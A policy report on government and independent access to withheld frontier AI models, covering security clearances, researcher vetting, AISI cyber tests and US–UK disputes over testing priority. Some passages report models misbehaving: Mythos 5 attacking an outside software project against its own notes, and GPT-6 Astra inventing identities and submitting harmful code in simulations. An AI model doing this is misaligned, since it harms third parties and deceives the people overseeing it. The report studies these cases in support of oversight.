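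The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's. The think tank gives no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But such favouritism would be hard to detect while the list of partners is secret.

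The government has a good reason to keep some of this classified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments might learn which weaknesses the agency cares about. That justifies hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not what a hospital or a security firm must show to become a trusted partner. Anthropic publishes such criteria for its own cyber tiers, and the European Union's AI Act states publicly when the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model.

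The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a compromise in October. NIST, which houses CAISI, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what those partners do. Federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the classified standards, because the NSA currently both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The reviewers could catch technical errors without making the tests public. But they would still work for the government, and rejected applicants would also need someone to appeal to.

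Anthropic's position is closer to that of its critics than its dispute with the government suggests. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could let a court examine the evidence for a ban like the one on Fable 5, in a closed hearing if the details were too dangerous to publish.

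## Security clearances for outside researchers

Governments already grant security clearances to people they judge eligible to see classified information, and a government could require one to study a withheld model. This would weaken a developer's main security argument for keeping critics out.

Most published proposals for security clearances cover related groups rather than outside researchers. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report from a legal think tank, proposes a national reserve of experts with clearances whom the US government could call up quickly in an AI crisis. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for clearances and extreme vetting of laboratory staff in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Hurel and colleagues come closest to covering outside researchers, listing clearance as one possible basis for deciding how much access an outside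 evaluator gets.

### How an American clearance works

Researchers can't apply for a clearance on their own. The process has five steps:

1. A government agency or an already cleared organisation sponsors the researcher's employer. Under the federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, an organisation can't apply for itself. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, bars a contractor's staff from classified information until the government has found the contractor itself eligible.
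2. The researcher fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use.
3. Investigators check records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the researcher. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress.
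4. An official called an adjudicator grants or refuses the clearance.
5. Software keeps checking criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person holds the clearance. This continuous vetting has largely replaced the repeat investigations that used to take place every five or ten years.

Even then, the researcher can't read everything at that level. They must also have a "need to know", meaning their work requires the particular material.

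Adjudicators follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 13 guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, personal conduct, finances, drugs, crime and past handling of protected information. Adjudicators consider the whole person, including how serious and recent any problem was, but must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

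Ordinary academic contacts can raise concerns under these rules. Contact with a foreign relative or professional associate counts against an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and the adjudicator considers which country is involved. A researcher with a co-author in Beijing would probably have to explain the relationship, though long-standing ties to the United States count in their favour.

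The main clearance levels are Secret and Top Secret. The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own versions, L and Q. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, L and Q also cover Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information, and even Restricted Data at the Secret level requires a Q. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as classified from the moment somebody produces them. A researcher who tests whether a model can help design a warhead might therefore need a Q to read the model's answers.

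### Times and costs

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy equivalent | L | Q |
| Average time for company applicants | 197 days | 243 days |
| Paperwork | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Price of the investigation, current system | $455 | $5,890 |
| Price of the investigation, new system | $845 | $6,000 |
| Continuous vetting | $6.95 a month | $6.95 a month |

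The times are DCSA figures from mid-2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The prices are what DCSA charges agencies outside the Defense Department, and they took effect on 1 October 2026 (DCSA 2025).

Other official figures show shorter waits, partly because they leave out some stages or cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 82 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearance, but this covers only the investigation. Until this year, the government also left out the slowest tenth of cases. By that older measure, the whole process took about 148 days for high-risk posts in early 2026, down from about 220 the previous summer. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed from 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what Congress and the public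 were told from 2020 to 2024 underestimated the delays.

A wait of 243 days is much too long for testing a particular model. A researcher who started the process on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, could expect a Top Secret clearance on 6 December, six months after Anthropic began selling a public model of the same class. Clearances could work only if researchers got them before anyone knew which model they would test, which is the idea behind LawAI's reserve.

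The government has a faster procedure for new staff. About 80% of those being vetted can start work on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This decision relies on clean forms, fingerprints and the most informative record checks. It recently took about 24 days for high-risk posts, though many agencies didn't report their times. Permission to start a job isn't permission to see secrets, but the procedure shows how quickly officials can do the basic checks.

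Money is a smaller obstacle. Investigating 100 researchers for Top Secret clearances would cost $589,000, plus about $8,300 a year for continuous vetting. The secure rooms and computers that classified work requires would cost extra.

Britain's system is similar but less tied to citizenship. Everyone in government work goes through a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment and criminal record. The higher levels are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting for top secret material, which includes a long interview about the applicant's private life. Applicants for these levels need a sponsor and must normally have lived in Britain for about three, five or ten years respectively, but foreigners can qualify for some posts. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the vetting agency was missing its targets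 for Developed Vetting. In its job advertisements, AISI has asked for the baseline check and preferred people eligible for the Counter-Terrorist Check, and has asked for higher levels only for some posts. The institute has therefore tested many unreleased models without requiring all its staff to hold a high clearance.

### Whether clearances prevent leaks

It is hard to show that clearances reduce leaks. People who fail vetting never get the secrets, so nobody can observe whether they would have leaked them, and spies who are never caught don't appear in the statistics. GAO put the clearance system on its high-risk list in 2018 partly because the government had no measures of how good its investigations were. The council's reports show that continuous vetting turns up unreported problems, but they don't establish that it stops leaks.

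About 3.9 million people are enrolled in one version of continuous vetting, judging by ClearanceJobs' figures for company staff. Very few of them are known to have leaked anything, but most people wouldn't leak secrets even without vetting.

Vetting can miss people who sell or leak secrets. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for money, passed two lie detector tests while he was spying. Edward Snowden, a contractor who took a huge number of NSA files in 2013, said he acted out of conscience, a motive that a check for debts or foreign ties is unlikely to catch. Jack Teixeira, a young airman with a Top Secret clearance, posted military secrets on Discord to impress online friends. He had kept his access even after his superiors caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job.

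Teixeira's case resembles the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April, which also involved a Discord group and someone who already had legitimate access to other material. In both cases, enforcing need to know would probably have helped more than another background check. Clearances also don't protect against stolen passwords or badly isolated test machines. Giving all of AISI's staff the highest clearance would not have stopped Mythos 5 from attacking a stranger's software project in July.

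Even a fairly good screening process has to reject many honest people to stop a few leakers. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants would leak a model within a year, and the process rejects half the leakers and 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 applicants, it would reject five leakers and about 500 honest researchers, and admit the other five leakers. Screening would lower the chance of at least one leak in a year from 4.9% to 2.6% for a group of 50 people with access, but only from 99.3% to 92.8% for a group of 5,000. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that vetting is most useful when the group is small.

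Leaking classified information is a serious crime, but a withheld model is normally a company's trade secret, so holding a clearance wouldn't by itself expose someone who leaked the model to the penalties for leaking classified information. If the government classified the model, the developer's own staff would need clearances to keep working on it.

ODNI's guidelines suggest a way around this. They also apply to "sensitive positions", in which someone working for or supporting an agency could harm national security even without seeing classified information. The definition includes consultants and people paid through grants. An agency could perhaps fund outside researchers and designate their posts as sensitive, but the agency would then choose which researchers to fund.

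### Who a citizenship rule would exclude

Foreigners can't hold an American clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the exception, a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access only up to the Secret level, covers one project and expires when that project ends.

The share of AI researchers this would exclude is uncertain, because the usual figures don't measure citizenship. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share without citizenship must be lower. The share without citizenship is probably higher among young researchers, since students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science,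 according to National Science Foundation surveys.

Evaluators work in teams, which makes the loss worse. If half of all qualified researchers were citizens, a team of six chosen only for skill would be all citizens just 1.6% of the time. An organization would have to split most of its teams or leave out some of its best people. The rules can also keep out citizens. LawAI warns that the standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley, and suggests waivers or shorter periods of scrutiny for critical experts who pose little risk.

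Some people want tighter rules on nationality. The America First Policy Institute objected that the June bar on foreign nationals covered Mythos 5 but left foreign employees free to use stronger models that their company hadn't disclosed. This is a gap if nationality is a good guide to risk. But excluding a few foreign evaluators would also achieve little, because many more foreign employees use the same models every day.

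### Publishing under a clearance

People who see the most sensitive intelligence agree in writing to let the government review anything they write about it before publication. The duty lasts for life and covers even fiction. In 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, although the government didn't argue in the case that the book contained classified information. Holders of ordinary Secret clearances have a narrower duty, but their agency or employer may still require review.

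Government review could remove the most useful parts of a safety paper. AISI's follow-up to the July incident reported that Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its notes told it not to. A reviewer might allow that finding but remove the transcripts, because they show how the attack worked. Other researchers then couldn't check whether the model had misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. METR may comment on Anthropic's redactions, but an author who explained what a government reviewer had removed could be revealing a secret.

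The government may also withhold results. In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the national cyber director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The report comes from a small investment site, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, other scientists might never read the work of a researcher who joined CAISI's tests.

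### The JASON group

Some outside scientists have combined secret work with public influence. JASON, a group of mostly university professors, has advised the US government since 1960. Members hold clearances, keep their academic jobs and do most of their work together over several weeks each summer. The group chooses its own new members.

In 1995, JASON studied whether the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons without testing them. The full report was classified, but a public summary explained its conclusion that the country did not need even very small tests. The study helped persuade President Clinton to seek a complete ban.

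A group for AI modeled on JASON could have members who already hold clearances when a new model appears, be small enough for vetting to make a difference, and publish a summary of its reasoning as well as its conclusions. JASON's members also earn their living elsewhere, so they can disappoint a sponsor without losing their main income.

JASON still needs sponsors, who agree on the questions with the group and control what it may release. The Defense Department ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because the agency in charge of nuclear weapons took over as sponsor. JASON also studies secrets that the government owns and can choose to share. A clearance does not give anyone the right to use a company's model, so an AI version of JASON would need the developers' consent or a new law.

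### Lighter ways to vet researchers

| Method | Basis for trust | Foreigners | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Proof of who the applicant is | Eligible | Reveals little about intentions |
| Institutional sponsorship | A university or evaluator vouches for the researcher | Eligible | Excludes independent researchers |
| Company background check | Records and foreign contacts | Eligible, within export rules | The developer can reject its critics |
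| Research data centre | An approved project and checks on results | Eligible, often after a period of residence | Checking results takes time and expertise |
| Government clearance | A full investigation and continuous vetting | Almost all excluded | Slow, and may restrict publication |

Sponsorship goes further than the identity checks OpenAI uses for cyber defenders, because the institution that vouches for a researcher also has something to lose. Many American universities already manage foreign researchers' access to sensitive technology to comply with export rules.

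Just Security proposes extending such controls to AI companies and matching the checks to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would face a review of their travel, finances and contacts abroad. Only the few who could move the weights or switch off safeguards would face checks based on the government's clearance guidelines. The proposal concerns employees, but it would suit outside researchers too. An evaluator who works through an interface would fall into the middle group, and the developer could assess a foreign researcher's contacts instead of their nationality.

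Export rules would still exclude some people from some work. Officials have a policy of refusing Chinese nationals access to technical data about weapons, so Just Security expects companies to bar them from certain weapons tests but not from the models in general.

Employment law also complicates company checks. In California, an employer that orders an investigative report on someone has to disclose the investigation and let the person ask for a copy, which is awkward if the report contains counterintelligence. A presidential memorandum in June offered AI companies government help with vetting. Just Security suggests that officials could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would be less fair than a real clearance in one respect. When the Department of Energy proposes to refuse someone a clearance, it lets them see the information used against them,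 whereas a researcher rejected on a secret recommendation might never learn about a simple mistake.

Schemes for access to confidential statistics work differently. Researchers who want to use the US Census Bureau's records on individuals and companies submit a project for approval, pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Foreigners can qualify if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. Researchers work in a controlled environment, and staff check their results before release. Britain's Office for National Statistics runs a similar scheme that includes training for researchers.

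Census officials check research based on confidential data to protect the people and companies in it, so they have no reason to remove a conclusion just because it is embarrassing. A public body could review research on withheld models in the same way, looking only for weights, trade secrets and dangerous instructions. Combined with hosted access that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, this would suit most safety research better than a clearance. It would be slower than checking statistics, because a reviewer reading a long transcript has to recognise a working cyberattack, while a census official can often apply fixed rules, such as a minimum number of people behind each figure.

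## Sharing withheld models with Britain and other allies

American companies have built nearly all the publicly known withheld models, so an allied government that wants to study one needs an American company's consent. During 2026, it also came to need the White House's tolerance. Among allied governments, Britain's has the fullest public record of testing withheld models.

### How AISI gets its models

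AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand a model, but leading developers have voluntarily let it test new models before release. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These state an intention to cooperate but don't oblige the companies to submit any particular model.

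Access varies by test, and for hacking tests it often includes a version of the model without cyber safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it restricts to verified defenders, so that AISI could test the model's hacking capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) also names CAISI, the American testing body, as a recipient of the model.

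### Tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. Capture-the-flag tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in one program. In a cyber range, the model has to link many steps into a complete attack.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

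The model got stuck in a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, although AISI later reported that it had completed both. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

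AISI soon ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These differences are too small to rank the models. AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than the two models' scores do, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed. If two models each had a 25% chance of completing The Last Ones on any attempt, their totals after 10 attempts each would differ about 79% of the time.

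Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and within weeks a government tester found that a rival's model was about as good at hacking. Neither company could have shown this as convincingly, because each has an interest in the result and neither could freely test the other's restricted models.

### The Zero Energy test

By the autumn, AISI needed a harder range, so it built several in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy's designers worked through the likely threats, had the network's security reviewed, and planted no route, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report. A model therefore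 had to find a weakness they had missed.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). No human helped the models during the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, far less than a professional penetration tester charges for a day. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

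The model's 12 straight successes show that it is reliable in this range. If its true success rate were below 74%, it would have had less than a 3% chance of succeeding every time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they all attacked the same one.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result doesn't apply to an ordinary customer. Nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the task was still hard for a strong model, but the mistake could have made the attack feasible for the two Astra models.

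The lack of defenders in Zero Energy may matter most. Irregular, a security firm, built the environments for Anthropic's hacking tests. In September, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. The model scored only 52% on evasion, which means avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy tested the skills that had improved but, without defenders, left out much of evasion.

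The NCSC still treated the result as urgent. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their resilience now. Because both Astra models solved the range every time, AISI can no longer use it in this form to tell which is better or to measure how much a successor has improved.

### What AISI added to the companies' reports

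Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then published a case in which the same model compromised a hardened network from start to finish, and said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two evaluators may have set different standards for "hardened", and Irregular's targets didn't have AISI's setup error.

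AISI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which a report on a single company's model rarely does. The gap between them affects how long withholding a model protects anyone. In AISI's 2025 tests of hacking skills, open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. AISI later found a narrower gap, but warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

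AISI's most surprising results were about model behaviour, first in the July incident and then in the September simulations with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model made up identities and submitted harmful code to simulated open-source projects. AISI published this while OpenAI was still preparing the release, when customers and other developers could make some use of the warning.

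For these tests, AISI mainly needed a model without its cyber safeguards, a large token allowance, access to the model's reasoning and permission to publish. It didn't need weights or activations. Permission to publish is what makes its work useful to people outside government. By contrast, the public knows about the American test of Mythos on classified systems only from a senator and an unnamed official.

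### The request to test in America first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations got access, and describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Anthropic gave no reason and didn't link the decision to the July incident, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

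A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said the request was justified because "they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

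That last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's April announcement that both governments had GPT-5.4-Cyber, though OpenAI didn't say there which government received it first. The claim fits the period since June better. Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for the US government to see a model before other "trusted partners" do, and the request applied the same principle to an ally.

What the companies did in response is only partly clear:

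| Model | Launch in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not submitted before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not submitted |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld; OpenAI didn't confirm it |
| GPT-6 Astra | After AISI's September tests | Tested before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Tested by 1 December; unclear whether before release |

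The evidence of government influence is strongest for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to admit domestic and international partners. This suggests that the government influenced the decision, although AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests may have contributed. The evidence is thinner for the models launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit, but it relies on Politico's account of the request, and neither company answered Kelly's questions.

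AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI didn't cut AISI off altogether. Perhaps OpenAI shared that model before the request arrived, or American testers had already finished with it.

Britain's public response was restrained. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Britain had few other options, since it had no law to invoke and no known contract guaranteeing access. The two countries' leaders had met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story broke.

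On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give models to AISI before release. The Straits Times repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) but got no immediate comment from the White House or the companies. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) calls the reversal a big win for Britain and says the British government was preparing to press for tougher AI security and international regulation.

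AISI's December results are consistent with a reversal, since OpenAI had given the institute two of its strongest models without cyber safeguards. The test included no Anthropic model, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other developers' models in the future. By December, Britain was again allowed to ask for access, but a company could still decline and the White House could still change its mind.

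### The European Union and other allies

Unlike AISI, the European Union has a legal right to examine models. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, can demand documents under Article 91 of the act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means.

This right may not reach the most tightly withheld models, because the act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market. A model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations might fall outside them. The office would have a stronger claim to Fable 5.2, which is on general sale and has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5.2. It could argue that evaluating the model properly requires a version without the safeguards.

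RUSI observes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Showing either body a dangerous result risks embarrassment, but the AI Office could also use the result as evidence for a fine. That helps explain why AISI has published more about withheld models than the AI Office, even though only the AI Office has statutory powers. The drawback of AISI's friendlier position became obvious in September.

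The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly joined Project Glasswing in the June expansion, which could help protect European networks but wouldn't give the AI Office an evaluation of the model. This access proved fragile when, ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, the June directive barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive and other developers at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI says the meeting didn't cover the directive and produced nothing conclusive.

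Japan, Canada and several other allies have their own AI safety institutes. In November 2024, ten members, including Japan, Canada, Britain, the United States and the European Commission, launched an international network of such bodies. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. The network helps its members agree on how to test models, but membership doesn't give them a right to access any company's model.

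The network's first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, which any member could download. That made it a good way to compare methods, but it did not test the harder problem of sharing a model that a company has withheld. Singapore's institute came closer in 2026 when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a secure enclave, though Google already sold that model.

### Three ways to share a model

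An ally can get direct access, take part in a joint test, or receive only the results.

| Method | What the ally can find out | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Whatever its own tests can reveal | More accounts and another test environment |
| Joint test on one host's machines | Answers to its own questions, if the host runs them faithfully | More people who see prompts and outputs, but no new environment |
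| Results only | What the first tester chose to examine and report | Almost none for the model; a report may still describe usable attacks |

With direct access, each ally needs its own accounts and usually its own machines for running agents. Suppose each institute's environment independently has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure like AISI's in July. If all ten founding members of the network tested the same agents separately, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 18%. The rules Anthropic introduced in August should lower that risk.

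Institutes can avoid much of this with a joint test, in which one hosts the model while others supply tasks and read the transcripts. A secure enclave could keep an ally's questions secret from the host, although the enclaves tried so far have handled only small models. Institutes can also work together on separate machines. When the American and British institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, each ran its own tests and they published the findings together. This divided the work but did little to reduce the model's exposure.

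Results alone are enough for some purposes. A Canadian hospital can learn from AISI's December report that it should improve its defences, without an OpenAI account. But a government deciding whether to allow a model into its power grid may want to test the model on the grid's own software, because nobody else will have done so.

### Whether American testers should go first

The stated reason for giving American agencies priority is that they need time to repair their own systems before others receive a powerful hacking tool. This is reasonable for a model that only a few people can use. Every extra tester adds some chance of a leak, and AISI had just had a serious incident of its own.

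The argument is much weaker once a company sells the model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol went on sale on 22 September, so anyone hostile to the United States could buy access to them. After that, withholding the models from AISI could protect only the versions with reduced safeguards. The administration would have reduced the danger more by delaying the launches, though that would have cost the companies much more.

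AISI could also start testing before the American agencies finish. If American testers take the full 30 days that the June order allows and the company launches the next day, AISI gets no time before release. If the company instead waits for AISI to take the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend, about four weeks, the two reviews delay the launch by 58 days. Testing in parallel would take 30 days. A short head start for American agencies, perhaps a week, would preserve some of the security benefit of going first. The public can't check whether officials considered this, because the White House's testing framework is secret.

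Britain pays for AISI, which Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. AISI publishes many of its results, so American companies, hospitals and agencies benefit without paying. If every government waited for another to do the testing, there would soon be fewer reports. Some Americans may still feel that allies are free riding, since American companies pay to build the models that allied governments ask to inspect. That argument is stronger against allies that rely on AISI's results and contribute no staff, test questions or money than it is against Britain.

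Export law gives the American government a stronger tool than a request. The June directive covered every foreign national, which on its face included AISI's foreign staff, and nothing publicly known would prevent another such directive. As RUSI puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". But the law also lets officials treat Britain differently from a rival. In 2024, the United States exempted much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia from the usual licences. A standing exemption for approved allied testers, if they isolate their machines and report incidents, would protect them from a sudden ban better than a reversal reported in a newspaper.

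Duplication is a fair complaint if two institutes run the same tests. If each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, identical tests will usually miss the same things, so the chance that both institutes miss it stays near 30%. With fully independent tests, it falls to 9%. Real evaluators fall somewhere in between, but the evidence from 2026 favours keeping more than one. GPT-6 Astra's results on AISI's range were more worrying than its earlier results against Irregular's hardened targets, and AISI's July test exposed behaviour that Anthropic had missed. American testers can also use classified information that AISI may lack, and AISI can publish findings that American agencies might keep secret.

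American priority also gives allies a reason to depend less on American models. RUSI warns that both the executive order and the June directive encourage this. It points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and to a British industry coalition, including BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese; Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An ally that switches to open weights can study its model without anyone's permission, so the United States loses the influence it had from controlling access.
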